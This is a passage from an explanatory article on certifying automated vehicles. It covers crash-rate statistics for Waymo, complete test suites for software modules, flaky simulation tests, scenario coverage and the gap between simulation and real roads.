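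The two sides disagree most sharply about deaths. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, divided Waymo's 127 million miles by its two fatal crashes and got about 64 million miles per death, which is worse than the 80 million for American drivers. The Argument replied that this comparison mixes units in the way described above, because it counts every fatal crash involving a Waymo but counts each death in the human figure only once, however many vehicles were in the crash. Counted by involvement, human drivers have a fatal crash about every 56 million miles, which puts Waymo slightly ahead. Koopman's preferred method divides each death among the vehicles in the crash, giving Waymo 0.47 deaths, or one per 270 million miles. Depending on the method, the same two crashes make Waymo look worse than human drivers, slightly better or more than three times better. The Argument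 accepts that nobody should draw a conclusion from so few deaths and relies instead on injuries and airbag deployments, which are stronger evidence.

Choosing which human drivers to compare against is a harder problem. Waymo compares itself with everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This shows how overall safety changes when its taxis replace average driving, but the standard in the UN's draft rules is closer to a competent and careful driver. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Impact NYC, a New York analysis, instead compared Waymo with the city's taxi and ride-hail drivers and found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes but a higher rate of serious ones. Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, rejects the finding. Waymo had only about three serious crashes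 in its 271 million miles, so one more or one fewer would change any such ratio by about a third.

### Which software drove the miles?

The 3/p rule assumes that the vehicle does not change, but Waymo's miles come from many releases of its software and hardware. The company defends pooling them by arguing that smaller samples give weaker statistics, and notes that researchers routinely combine data from several manufacturers when they study features such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for judging the whole programme's effect on road safety, but a certificate concerns the version that is about to go on the road.

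Liu doubts it is fair to compare a record spanning versions 1.0 to 3.0 with that of human drivers. Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major updates, although Bayesian methods might let them keep part of the credit for earlier miles. The reported reduction in injury crashes has been steady so far. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites 80 per cent at 7.1 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 82 per cent at 220 million. But these totals are cumulative, so years of good driving could mask a bad recent release.

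Waymo's last two reports imply that it drives about four million miles a week. Suppose one release runs on the whole fleet for eight weeks, or 32 million miles. Human drivers would have about 120 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo, at its usual rate, about 21, so a release that doubled Waymo's injury rate would probably be noticeable. But human drivers would be expected to have only 0.4 deaths over the same distance, so a release three times as deadly as human drivers would still have a 30 per cent chance of causing none before its successor replaced it.

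Even the injury figures are available only after the release has been driving on public roads for weeks. Waymo decides whether a vehicle is safe enough before each release, using a safety case that draws on simulation and other tests. It says its crash comparison is not meant for making that decision.

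## Can a test suite be both complete and sound?

A manufacturer that has to judge a software release before it has driven any miles relies on tests. Ideally, every good version would pass and every faulty one would fail. Computer scientists have known since the 1970s how to build such test suites for small programs that meet certain assumptions.

### Sound, exhaustive and complete

Let S be a reference model, which describes exactly what a piece of software should do, and let M be the implementation, the program the engineers wrote. M conforms to S if it gives the same outputs as S for every sequence of inputs. A test consists of one sequence of inputs and the outputs S gives for it, and M passes if its outputs match.

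A test suite is sound if every conforming program passes all of its tests. It is exhaustive if every program that does not conform fails at least one of them. A complete suite is both, so a program passes exactly when it conforms. Either property is easy to get without the other. An empty suite is sound because no program can fail it, and a suite containing a test that no program can pass is exhaustive.

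No finite test suite is complete for every conceivable program. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that if the longest test has N inputs, a program can behave correctly for N inputs and go wrong on the next one. Testers therefore have to state which faulty programs they consider possible. A suite is complete only with respect to this set, called the fault domain.

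### Four steps from a model to a test suite

In *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems*, Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021) propose complete test suites for the software modules of self-driving vehicles, trains and aircraft. Their example is the controller of a driverless freight train. It chooses whether to accelerate, coast or brake based on the train's position and speed, an obstacle sensor and permission to proceed to a certain point on the track.

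The inputs include positions and speeds, which can take infinitely many values, so the engineers first group the inputs into equivalence classes. They list the conditions that the model's decisions depend on, such as whether there is an obstacle or whether the train is above its maximum speed, and form every combination that can occur. The model treats all inputs in a class alike. The train controller has 28 classes, one of which covers every situation in which the power is off.

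They then reduce the model to a finite state machine, which is always in one of a limited number of states. Its current state and the next input determine its output and its next state. For the train, the machine has six states, its inputs are the 28 classes, and its outputs are the three commands.

The third step applies a test strategy that is known to be complete for finite state machines. The classic one is the W-method. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) describes each W-method test as three input sequences joined together. The first takes the machine to a particular state. The second is up to k + 1 arbitrary inputs, where k is how many more states the implementation might have than the model. The third produces different outputs in different states, which reveals where the machine has ended up. Eder and colleagues used a later method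 that needs fewer tests, and it gave them about 600, none longer than four inputs.

Finally, they translate the tests back into real inputs by choosing one concrete value from each class, such as a stationary train with permission to travel 10 kilometres. Huang and Peleska had proved in earlier work that the suite stays complete after this translation.

The guarantee holds only if the implementation uses the same conditions as the model, because otherwise the classes are wrong, and has no more states than the tester allowed for. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs cannot check either requirement. Eder and colleagues argue that the source code of safety-critical software has to be available anyway, so engineers can check both by static analysis, which means examining the code without running it.

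### A braking module for the shuttle

For example, a small module in the shuttle receives the distance to the nearest person ahead ten times a second and outputs "brake" or "drive". The threshold is 20 metres, the stopping distance at 30 km/h. Because the perception software may briefly fail to detect a person, the module keeps braking for one more cycle after the distance rises above 20 metres. This requires two states.

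| State | Input "near" (20 metres or less) | Input "far" (more than 20 metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Brake, change to Braking | Drive, stay in Driving |
| Braking | Brake, stay in Braking | Brake, change to Driving |

The module starts in Driving, and one "near" input takes it to Braking. A "far" input distinguishes the two states, because the module responds to it by driving in one and braking in the other. If the implementation has no extra states, the W-method gives three tests once the tester drops any that only repeat the beginning of a longer test.

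| Inputs | Expected outputs |
|---|---|
| far, far | drive, drive |
| near, near, far | brake, brake, brake |
| near, far, far | brake, brake, drive |

The slides for Eder and colleagues' talk, *Complete Agent-driven Model-based Testing for Autonomous Systems* (2021), include an example of the same size, a train module with two input classes and three tests.

Suppose a programmer types 15 metres instead of 20 as the threshold. If the tester uses 12 metres for "near" and 35 metres for "far", the faulty program passes all three tests, because 12 is below both thresholds and 35 is above both. The guarantee does not apply because the code does not use the model's condition. Static analysis would show the comparison with 15, and the tester would then split the "near" class at 15 metres and add a test at, say, 17 metres, which the program fails. A simpler precaution is to test with 20.0 and 20.1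 metres. If distances arrive in steps of 0.1 metres, only the correct threshold gives the right answer for both.

The same tests reject a program that brakes at 26 metres, which might be the better choice on a wet road. Rejecting it is right if the program must match the model exactly. If the module only has to brake whenever a person is within 20 metres, the cautious program meets the requirement, so the suite is not sound, though still exhaustive. Eder and colleagues think exhaustive suites are often good enough, since they still find every error and only occasionally raise a false alarm.

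### A fault in a hidden state

Suppose a programmer worries that the shuttle could wait forever in front of a lamp post it has mistaken for a person. He adds a timer that releases the brakes at the third "near" input in a row. The program now needs a third state to record that the last two inputs were "near", but it still passes all three tests because none of them contains more than two "near" inputs in a row. If a child stands on the crossing for three inputs, the program outputs brake, brake, drive.

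A tester who had allowed for one extra state would have found the fault. The W-method then gives six tests, and one of them is near, near, near, far. But a realistic timer might wait for five seconds, or 50 cycles, which takes 49 extra states. For this module, the W-method gives 3 × 2ᵏ tests when the tester allows for k extra states, so 49 extra states require about 1.7 quadrillion tests. Running them at a million per second would take more than 50 years.

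Larrauri and Bloem (2022) state in *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* that, in the worst case, the number of tests in the W-method grows with the square of the number of states in the model, multiplied by the number of inputs raised to the power k + 1. The exponential growth comes from the arbitrary inputs in the middle of each test, which they consider unavoidable. Applying this rule to the train controller's 600 tests gives a rough idea of how many more tests each extra state would require.

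| Extra states allowed for | Tests for the shuttle module (2 input classes) | Tests for the train controller (28 input classes, rough) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 600 |
| 1 | 6 | 17,000 |
| 2 | 12 | 470,000 |
| 5 | 96 | 10 billion |

Vaandrager and Melse point out that a tester who cannot see the code has no sensible reason to assume that there are few extra states, because each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. Their example is a two-state turnstile that unlocks when somebody inserts a coin. A published suite of five tests finds every fault in turnstile programs with up to three states. A faulty program with five states passes all five tests but fails on the sequence coin, push, coin, push.

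Vaandrager and Melse therefore limit how deeply a state may be hidden rather than the number of states. Their fault domain contains programs in which every state lies within k inputs of a state that the tester already knows how to reach. They proved that the W-method and several related methods are complete for this much larger domain, although some newer, more efficient methods are not. For the shuttle module, the six tests cover programs with up to five states instead of three. For a server program with 55 states and 13 inputs, k = 2 covers programs with up to 9,309 states. The tests would still miss the five-second timer, because its last state is 49 inputs deep.

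Eder and colleagues avoid the problem by reading the code, where the timer would appear as a counter. The engineers can then delete it or add it to the model, which would then have 51 states, none of them hidden. The W-method would need roughly 5,000 tests at most. Adding the timer to the model would also let a reviewer see that the module releases the brakes in front of a person. The tests could never reveal that, because they use the model as the standard for correct behavior.

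### Who decides what is correct?

The braking module's tests start from an input such as "person at 12 metres". They prove that the module brakes when it receives that message, but the module depends on the perception software to send it. Testing perception the same way would require a condition that separates camera images with a person in them from all others, and Salay and colleagues doubted that anyone could write one. Eder and colleagues exclude neural networks from their proposal, along with systems too complex to model comprehensively.

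The shuttle's manoeuvres raise a different difficulty, which concerns the "test oracle", meaning whatever distinguishes a right result from a wrong one. The braking module's oracle is its model, which allows one answer to each input, whereas the shuttle behind the parked van has more than one right answer. Kocsis and colleagues have extended the W-method to machines that may respond to the same input in several ways, but somebody still has to write down every permitted response, which is hardly possible for driving on a street.

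In practice, testers check a list of rules. A standard benchmark for CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, counts violations such as collisions, running red lights and blocking other vehicles. A shuttle that passed 20 centimetres from a child without touching her would break none of the benchmark's rules. Developers also ask experts to judge the results, but *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) warns that their verdicts depend on experience and can be subjective.

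### When the same test gives different results

Software engineers call a test flaky if the same program sometimes passes it and sometimes fails. Simulated driving tests are often flaky, which undermines soundness because a good program may fail them.

In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 benchmark scenarios in CARLA ten times each with the same driving software. In 96 of them, or 43.6 per cent, the results differed between runs. The rule against colliding with other vehicles was one of the two most affected. In one scenario, a neighbouring car sometimes cut in ahead of the test vehicle and caused a severe crash, and sometimes stayed behind and caused a milder one.

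That percentage overstates how often a pass turns into a fail. Osikowicz and colleagues compared the number of violations in each run, so a scenario with one collision in some runs and two in others counts as flaky even though the software failed every time. Flakiness also depended heavily on the setup. Only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky when they used different driving software in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator without pedestrians.

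In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, two runs already differed within the first three sets of sensor data, which points to the way the simulator starts up. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect parallel tasks that finish in a varying order, as well as small rounding errors that grow as the vehicles react to one another. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) reports that communication delays and varying processing times can also make a mobile robot behave differently on identical inputs.

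Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeFT*, tested more directly whether passes and failures repeat. They used eight published tools to generate 6,158 scenarios for Apollo, the open-source driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, and found 658 collisions. They repeated each of these scenarios nine times. Each repetition reproduced 86 to 91 per cent of the collisions, but only 471 (72 per cent) happened every time. In one scenario, Apollo sometimes turned left from a lane meant for going straight and hit a car waiting at a red light, but it avoided the crash in 16 of 20 runs.

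Huai and colleagues traced the variation to timing. Apollo's planning module, which chooses the vehicle's path, always gives the same output for the same input, but in a live simulation the messages from other modules reach it at slightly different times from run to run. They recorded the messages and replayed them to the planning module alone, which reproduced the faulty path every time for all 658 collisions.

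The replayed tests are repeatable but not exhaustive. A new version of the planner passes once it no longer produces the old faulty path, even if its new path leads to a different crash.

### Repeated runs and pass envelopes

For tests of the whole vehicle, engineers can accept any result within a range, called a pass envelope, and repeat the test many times. Suppose the shuttle has to stop for a person on the crossing, and the model stops it exactly three metres short of the line. A test that required exactly three metres would fail every real shuttle, so the engineers might accept any stop between one and five metres from the line. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021), which Eder co-wrote, similarly recommends that testers decide how much variation they can tolerate between identical simulator runs, then check that the simulator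 stays within that limit.

Even with an envelope, a good shuttle may miss it occasionally. Suppose this happens in 1 per cent of runs because of simulator noise, and the engineers run the test 100 times. If they require a perfect score, they will reject the good shuttle 63 per cent of the time. If they allow up to three misses, they will reject it only 2 per cent of the time, and a faulty shuttle that misses in 10 per cent of runs will pass less than 1 per cent of the time. But a shuttle that misses in 3 per cent of runs will still pass about 65 per cent of the time. The test is now nearly sound, and nearly exhaustive for large faults, but it often passes shuttles with small ones. More runs would reduce this problem but never eliminate it.

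An allowance of this kind suits stopping positions but not collisions. If the simulated shuttle hits the child in one run out of 100, the engineers need to find out why before they can dismiss the crash as noise. They repeat such a test to catch rare failures. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend at least ten runs per scenario as a rule of thumb. Apollo's illegal left turn led to a crash in a fifth of runs, so ten runs leave an 11 per cent chance of missing the problem, and 14 runs bring that chance below 5 per cent. For a crash that happens once in 100 runs, getting below 5 per cent takes about 300 runs.

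That much repetition takes a lot of computing time. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports an average of 13 minutes per scenario in CARLA. At that speed, 300 runs of each of 200 scenarios would take one computer about a year and a half, or 100 computers five or six days. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, therefore examined whether machine learning could identify flaky tests from fewer runs. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a search for failures that occur in two different simulators. This reduces false alarms, but it may also discard real faults that only one of the simulators is good enough to show.

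### Complete tests for modules, coverage for the system

Eder and colleagues would use complete test suites for modules, where the models are small and the software can run without a simulated world. For the whole vehicle, they would accept a measured degree of coverage instead of completeness.

Joining up the module tests would not give useful system tests, because a complete suite takes the shortest route to each state, and that route is often physically unrealistic. In one of the train's tests, the controller's input puts the train far from its destination and, one step later, almost there. This is a reasonable check of how the module handles a bad position signal, but no real journey looks like this. For system tests, Eder and colleagues therefore derive whole journeys from a larger model that includes the laws of motion. They would run most of these in simulation and some on the real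 vehicle.

They decide how many journeys the real vehicle needs by counting transitions, the steps from one state to the next in the module models. For the most critical functions, the tests on the real vehicle should together trigger every transition that occurs in normal operation. The complete suites have already shown that the code matches the models, so triggering every transition in a model also exercises the corresponding code on the real hardware. The simulated tests could count towards a certificate only if future standards accepted simulators as faithful copies of the hardware.

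The position paper does not include a trial of the whole method, and a train is an easier case than a shuttle because it cannot leave its track and the signalling system keeps other trains away. The shuttle's braking module has only four transitions, and the shuttle could trigger all of them in a single trip by approaching the crossing, stopping for a pedestrian and driving on. Full transition coverage would not show how the shuttle responds to the child on the scooter, because it only counts steps in the software. Coverage of traffic situations needs a separate measure.

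## How well can scenarios and simulation stand in for the open road?

Scenario-based testing measures coverage by the traffic situations tested, rather than by kilometres driven or software steps run. Engineers list the situations a vehicle may meet, test it in each one and track how much of the list they have covered. They run most of these tests in simulation, so the result depends on the quality of both the list and the simulator.

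### From a described situation to a verdict

The PEGASUS project describes each scenario at three levels, as Koopman and colleagues explain. A functional scenario is plain text, such as "a car pulls into the shuttle's lane just ahead of it". A logical scenario gives a range for each relevant quantity, such as a gap of 2 to 20 metres. A concrete scenario takes one value from each range, such as a shuttle at 30 km/h, a car at 20 km/h and a gap of 8 metres. Only a concrete scenario can run in a simulator or on a track. A test oracle then determines whether the vehicle passed. A collision does not always mean failure, because in some situations it is the safest choice left.

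*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cut-in test that University of Michigan researchers built from real traffic. They extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public dataset of recorded driving. The test treats the vehicle as a black box and cannot set its speed, so they described each cut-in only by the gap and the difference in speed. For each pair of values, they calculated how hard the vehicle would have to brake to avoid a crash and compared that with how hard human drivers had braked. A case counted as high-risk if fewer than one driver in a hundred had braked that hard, and as infeasible if none had. They discarded the infeasible and trivial cases and drew 36 tests from the rest, most densely from the high-risk region. Each test ran three times, and a single collision meant failure.

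Autoware, an open-source driving system, passed this test without a collision, although it overreacted to the other car in about four-fifths of the runs. It passed 6 of the 14 driving skills that Liu and colleagues tested. It clearly failed with pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk, hitting them in 79 per cent of runs. It also failed the unprotected left turn, with about 7 collisions in 273 runs, but that result depends on how strict the rule is.

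### Cutting down 100,000 tests

A fuller description of a cut-in ahead of the shuttle might use five quantities instead of two: the shuttle's speed, the other car's speed, the gap, the time the lane change takes and the height of the sun, which can dazzle a camera. With ten values for each, there are 100,000 concrete tests. At 13 minutes per run, the CARLA average mentioned earlier, one computer would need about two and a half years to run each test once. A sixth quantity with ten values would raise the total to a million tests. Even the full set can miss a failure that occurs only between two of the chosen values.

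Combinatorial selection reduces the number of tests by covering every combination of values for any two or three quantities, rather than for all five. Five quantities form ten pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of values, which makes 1,000 combinations to cover. Each test covers ten of them, one for each pair, so at least 100 tests are needed. The same reasoning gives a minimum of 1,000 tests for combinations of three. Real test suites are usually somewhat larger, because it is rarely possible to cover every combination without repeating some.

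But the suite can miss failures that need more conditions than it combines. If the shuttle crashes only when a short gap, a slow car and a low sun coincide, 100 tests have at most a one in ten chance of including that combination. In other fields, studies of software error reports found no failure that needed more than six conditions at once. Nobody has comparable records for automated vehicles, and *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that combinatorial selection still lacks a systematic way to decide how much coverage is enough.

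Engineers can also test the functional layers separately. The height of the sun affects what the cameras see but not how the planner should respond to a car 8 metres ahead. Testing the planner therefore means varying only the other four quantities, which takes 10,000 tests. If perception depends only on the gap and the sun, testing it takes another 100, so the total falls from 100,000 to 10,100.

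A 2019 calculation applied this idea to nine motorway scenarios for a Level 3 system. Covering every combination of three conditions took 6.8 million tests for the complete system and about 50,000 for the separate layers, roughly 130 times fewer. For combinations of ten conditions, testing the layers separately took about 20 times fewer tests, but that still left 31 trillion. The engineers assumed the quantities and the number of values for each. They also assumed that a simpler subsystem fails on simpler combinations, which accounts for the largest part of the reduction. They did not show that tests of the layers can replace tests of the whole. If perception reports the car a fraction of a second late and the planner brakes a little gently, the shuttle could hit the car even though each layer is within its own limit.

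The third way to shorten the list is to restrict the ODD. If the shuttle never exceeds 30 km/h and other cars on its route stay below 50, testing speeds in steps of 10 km/h leaves three values for the shuttle and five for the other car, which shrinks the full set to 15,000 tests. A pairwise suite would not shrink, because its size depends on the quantities with the most values, which here are the gap, the timing and the sun. Restricting the ODD removes more tests by eliminating whole scenarios, such as merging onto a motorway.

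The developer can then widen the ODD in stages, as Koopman and Wagner suggested. Letting the shuttle drive at up to 50 km/h would add 10,000 cut-in tests to the 15,000, and a roundabout on a new route would add new scenarios. Koopman and colleagues proposed certifying in stages too. An authority would certify a vehicle for one well-defined ODD and its traffic rules, and the manufacturer would need further certification to go beyond either. They expected the cost of discovering what the vehicle must handle to rise with the size of the ODD. Staging spreads that cost over time, and experience on the first route helps the developer write the scenario list for the second.

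### Coverage and proportion

A developer who has cut the list down has to show what the remaining tests cover. *WM-Cov* (2026), a proposal for measuring this, sorts each test into categories along several dimensions, including the ODD, the type of interaction and the level of risk. Coverage of one dimension is the share of its categories that appear in at least one test. Pairwise coverage is the equivalent share for combinations of categories from two dimensions, and the final score is a weighted average of both measures. Suppose the shuttle's tests include every combination of dry, wet or foggy weather with daylight, dusk or darkness, except fog in darkness. Coverage of each dimension is 100 per cent, but pairwise coverage is eight out of nine. The score depends on how the categories and weights are chosen.

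Coverage does not show whether a test suite contains scenarios in realistic proportions. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) compares the suite with the road using the total variation distance. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of proportions, so it runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they do not overlap.

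| Conditions | Share of the shuttle's driving | Share of the test suite | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, daylight | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Dry, dark | 15% | 20% | 5 points |
| Wet, daylight | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
| Wet, dark | 5% | 15% | 10 points |

In this invented example the differences add up to 40 points, so the distance is half that, or 0.20. The distance also equals the largest gap for any group of conditions. Here that group is wet or dark driving, which makes up 60 per cent of the tests and 40 per cent of the driving.

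Nobody knows the exact shares on the road. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues at the University of Warwick estimate them from limited observations and a range of prior assumptions, which gives an interval instead of a single distance between the suite and the road. In their worked example, five yes-or-no factors create 32 categories, and a suite of 1,600 scenarios deliberately includes extra bad weather, night driving and heavy traffic. They report a distance of 0.001 to 0.005 and call the suite highly representative. But the example appears to use the suite's own counts as the road observations. If so, the two were bound to agree. The researchers list the dependence between suite and road data as a problem for future work. The arithmetic is sound, but the method still needs to be tested on independent data.

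A perfectly representative test suite would also be poor at finding faults, because most of its tests would be uneventful. Koopman and colleagues want the mix of tests to reflect how severe the possible harm is as well as how likely. The Michigan group reconciles representativeness with fault-finding by making its tests more dangerous than ordinary driving and correcting for the extra danger afterwards, as described below.

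Some conditions belong in the suite even though they lie outside the ODD. The shuttle stays in the depot when it snows, but snow may start while it is halfway to the hospital. OASISS, a framework the University of Warwick developed with the self-driving company Wayve, first checks whether the datasets include such conditions, then whether their frequencies match those in the place of deployment. The university's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) gives the example of a system that is not designed for snow but will operate in London, where snow sometimes falls. A developer who misses a requirement may argue that the system is safe anyway, so the final step is again a reviewed argument.

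### Searching for situations nobody listed

Every method so far starts from a list of situations that somebody thought of or recorded. Testers use fault injection to look for problems the list misses. For example, they might delay a message, shift a pedestrian's reported position by half a metre or delete her from three messages in a row. At ten messages per second, the deletion could delay braking by 0.3 seconds, and at 30 km/h the shuttle would travel 2.5 metres further. If it would normally stop three metres short of the crossing, it would now stop only half a metre short.

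Koopman and colleagues recommend replacing the perception software with a noise model, which lets simulated tests run much faster than real time. "Fuzzing" varies the noise, the scene and the behaviour of other road users around a known scenario. Adversarial testing, as described in *Ensuring Safety in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Frischknecht-Gruber, Ricchiuto and colleagues, 2023), also includes altered sensor inputs, sudden obstacles and cyberattacks on the vehicle's communications.

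Testers have to choose which variations of a scenario to run. If they draw them at random with realistic frequencies, they can estimate how often the vehicle fails, but most runs turn up no failures. If they use near misses to choose the next variations, they find more faults but can no longer tell how common those faults are.

Importance sampling lets a simulator make rare dangers more common and then corrects the crash rate statistically. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its second test on this method. Suppose a human driver runs a certain red light once in 10,000 approaches. The simulator makes it happen once in ten, 1,000 times too often, and counts each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. The vehicle being tested meets far more danger per mile, but the estimated crash rate is still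 correct for ordinary traffic if the original frequencies were right.

Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated test town in this traffic. Its estimated crash rate was one per 330 miles, compared with one per 333,000 miles for human drivers in Michigan. The laps also exposed a fault that was not on any scenario list. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular position relative to Autoware, the software replanned its path and then froze. Most merging cars did not trigger the fault. Liu and colleagues reported it to Autoware's developers, who fixed it.

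Ordinary driving situations are worth testing as well as unusual ones. Part I of the study cites a finding that over 90 per cent of automated vehicles' crashes occurred without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This does not mean ordinary conditions are riskier per mile, since most driving takes place in them, but a test suite made up only of rare cases would miss most crashes.

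### When to believe a simulated pass

For *Paving the Roadway for Safety of Automated Vehicles* (2017), Knauss, Schröder and colleagues consulted 26 researchers and practitioners in vehicle testing in 2015 and 2016. The participants raised simulation more than any other topic, and one of their open questions was whether a certificate could be based on it at all. Regulators have since accepted simulation as part of the evidence, and the UN's new rules set requirements for the test tools. But it remains an open technical question whether a vehicle that passes a test in simulation would also pass it on the road.

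*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a simulator can mislead, false confidence and false alarms. False confidence is the worse error for a certificate. If simulated brakes grip better than real ones, for example, the shuttle passes tests that it would fail on the street. A false alarm occurs if simulated rain blinds the lidar more than real rain does, and engineers then spend weeks on a fault that does not exist.

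Testers can replace the simulated parts with real ones step by step, but each step makes tests slower and fewer.

| Test | What is real | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop | The driving software | Sensors, vehicle and traffic are all models |
| Hardware in the loop | Also the onboard computer or other parts | The signals that reach them are still artificial |
| Test track | The whole vehicle and the road surface | Few scenarios, with dummies for people |
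| Open road | Everything | Dangerous events are rare and nobody can repeat them exactly |

No method in the table lets testers repeat a dangerous situation with real human behaviour. Izquierdo Gonzalo, Salinas Maldonado and colleagues (*Testing predictive automated driving systems*, 2022) ran into this limit on a French test track. Their vehicle was meant to anticipate whether a pedestrian would cross, partly from eye contact, so they used a dummy whose head turned towards the car. This fairly tests whether the software detects a turning head, but a dummy doesn't hesitate or change its mind as a real pedestrian might.

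Engineers usually check a simulator by running the same concrete scenarios physically and in simulation, then comparing the results. For the shuttle, they might stage 30 crossings on a track, simulate the same 30 and compare stopping positions and verdicts. Even if all 30 verdicts agree, the disagreement rate could still be as high as 10 per cent under the 3/n rule from the mileage calculation. The comparison also leaves out crossings that engineers cannot stage, which are the ones for which the simulator is most useful.

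Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and real driving. Of these, 94 per cent reported some measurement or validation, but only 61 studies combined several kinds of measure, such as the accuracy of the sensor data, the vehicle's motion and the safety outcome. Showing only that simulated images look more realistic does not establish whether the test result would change.

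The Michigan simulation did well on one such comparison. Its simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan police records, and the mix of crash types resembled that in Ann Arbor. Liu and colleagues had no real data to check the simulated traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights. More importantly, they bypassed perception and gave Autoware the exact position of every road user. The estimate of one crash per 330 miles therefore excludes crashes caused by perception errors, such as missing a pedestrian, which a real vehicle with the same software could also make.

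Sensor input is the hardest part to simulate. A camera model has to reproduce glare, reflections and blur, and lidar and radar need their own models of how materials reflect. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a paper on simulated rain, argues that even a controlled, repeatable test condition must be validated against real data to be credible. A tester may set the simulator to heavy rain and get the same rain every time, without knowing whether it degrades a camera image as much as a real downpour.

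Matching outputs on real and synthetic images may not be enough to validate a simulation. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) examines whether perception models also rely on the same parts of a scene in both. The researchers used ten image generators to produce synthetic counterparts of 96 real street images. Three trained models processed both versions. One chose a steering angle, one marked the drivable road and one marked lane lines. For every image, the researchers searched for a small change that would shift the model's output by a set amount. The pixels that had to change show which parts of the scene the output depends on.

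In 426 of the 2,880 resulting comparisons, or 15 per cent, the synthetic image ranked well on appearance and output but poorly on the evidence behind the output. A steering model might choose the same angle in both images while relying on the lane edge in the real one and on an oddity in the sky in the synthetic one. Such a model could pass in simulation because of a feature that does not exist on the road.

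Safaei and colleagues ranked the cases against one another, so a "good" match means only better than most of the others, and the 15 per cent is not a rate of dangerous errors. The matches were also weak overall. The drivable areas that the model marked in real and synthetic images overlapped by just 38 to 58 per cent on average, depending on the generator. A second method of locating the evidence agreed with the first for only one of the three models. The study does establish that agreement between outputs is a poor predictor of agreement between reasons. On scenes held out from the generators' training, the correlation between the two was close to zero for all three models.

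For the shuttle, simulation currently gives stronger evidence about planning than about perception. Engineers can reasonably use 15,000 simulated cut-ins to check how the planner responds to a car at a known position, but they need recorded or live data from the route to show that the cameras will detect that car in low sun.

### A shared list and the temptation to tune

Each company spends heavily to find difficult scenarios and has little reason to share them. Koopman and colleagues, including the York safety engineer John McDermid, proposed a library that would reward sharing. Their report came out under the name of FiveAI, which was developing self-driving technology, so it reflects a developer's interest in protecting trade secrets as well as the public's interest in safety.

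Under the proposal, developers submit scenarios to a British certification authority. The authority adds a scenario to the catalogue for an ODD if, for example, it is likely enough to occur there or more than one developer has run and passed it. The submitter decides whether the scenario becomes public. Independent test houses then run every applicant's vehicle through the whole catalogue in simulation, including the private scenarios, and a published test oracle determines the result. An applicant who fails a private scenario learns only the general type of failure, such as "failed in interaction with a cyclist".

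Developers gain from submitting hard scenarios because their competitors then have to pass them. The same incentive could lead a company to submit bizarre cases that only its own vehicle handles, so Koopman and colleagues say the authority should make sure that secret, highly unlikely scenarios don't block applicants. Their model is mobile phone testing, where two separate organisations must reproduce a new test before it becomes mandatory. The catalogue for 3G phones grew from tens of tests to thousands within several quarters.

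The secrecy is meant to stop manufacturers from tuning vehicles to the tests. Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues warn that manufacturers can optimise a vehicle for known scenarios while its performance in real traffic remains unknown. They consider track tests especially vulnerable, and open-road tests less so, because every run on a track is nearly identical. If the published list contained a child who steps out from behind a white van 12 metres ahead, a manufacturer could make the shuttle slow down for white vans. The shuttle would pass the test but fail to slow for a bus shelter, which could also hide a child.

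Safety Pool, a database that Warwick researchers help to run, is already a working library of scenarios. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, companies earn credits for the scenarios they submit, which are scored for originality and validity, and spend those credits on access to other scenarios. This solves the problem of sharing, but companies could still tune their systems to the test, since they can get the same scenarios that an examiner might use.

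Authorities could publish the functional and logical scenarios and keep the concrete values secret. A manufacturer would know that the exam includes a child behind an obstacle, but not the obstacle, the distance or the child's speed, and the examiner could draw new values for every application. Preparing for such an exam would be much closer to learning to drive. In the Michigan tests, traffic similarly starts and behaves differently on every lap.

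## Why can a small change undo a safety certificate?

Every result in the shuttle's file describes the vehicle as it was when tested. The 50,000 simulated approaches to the school crossing show how software version 1.0 behaves with the sensors in their approved positions, on a model of the street at the time. If the engineers release version 1.1 to cope with children on fast scooters, the old results are evidence that it is safe only if version 1.1 would have produced them too. That may well be true, but it is a new claim that nothing in the file supports.

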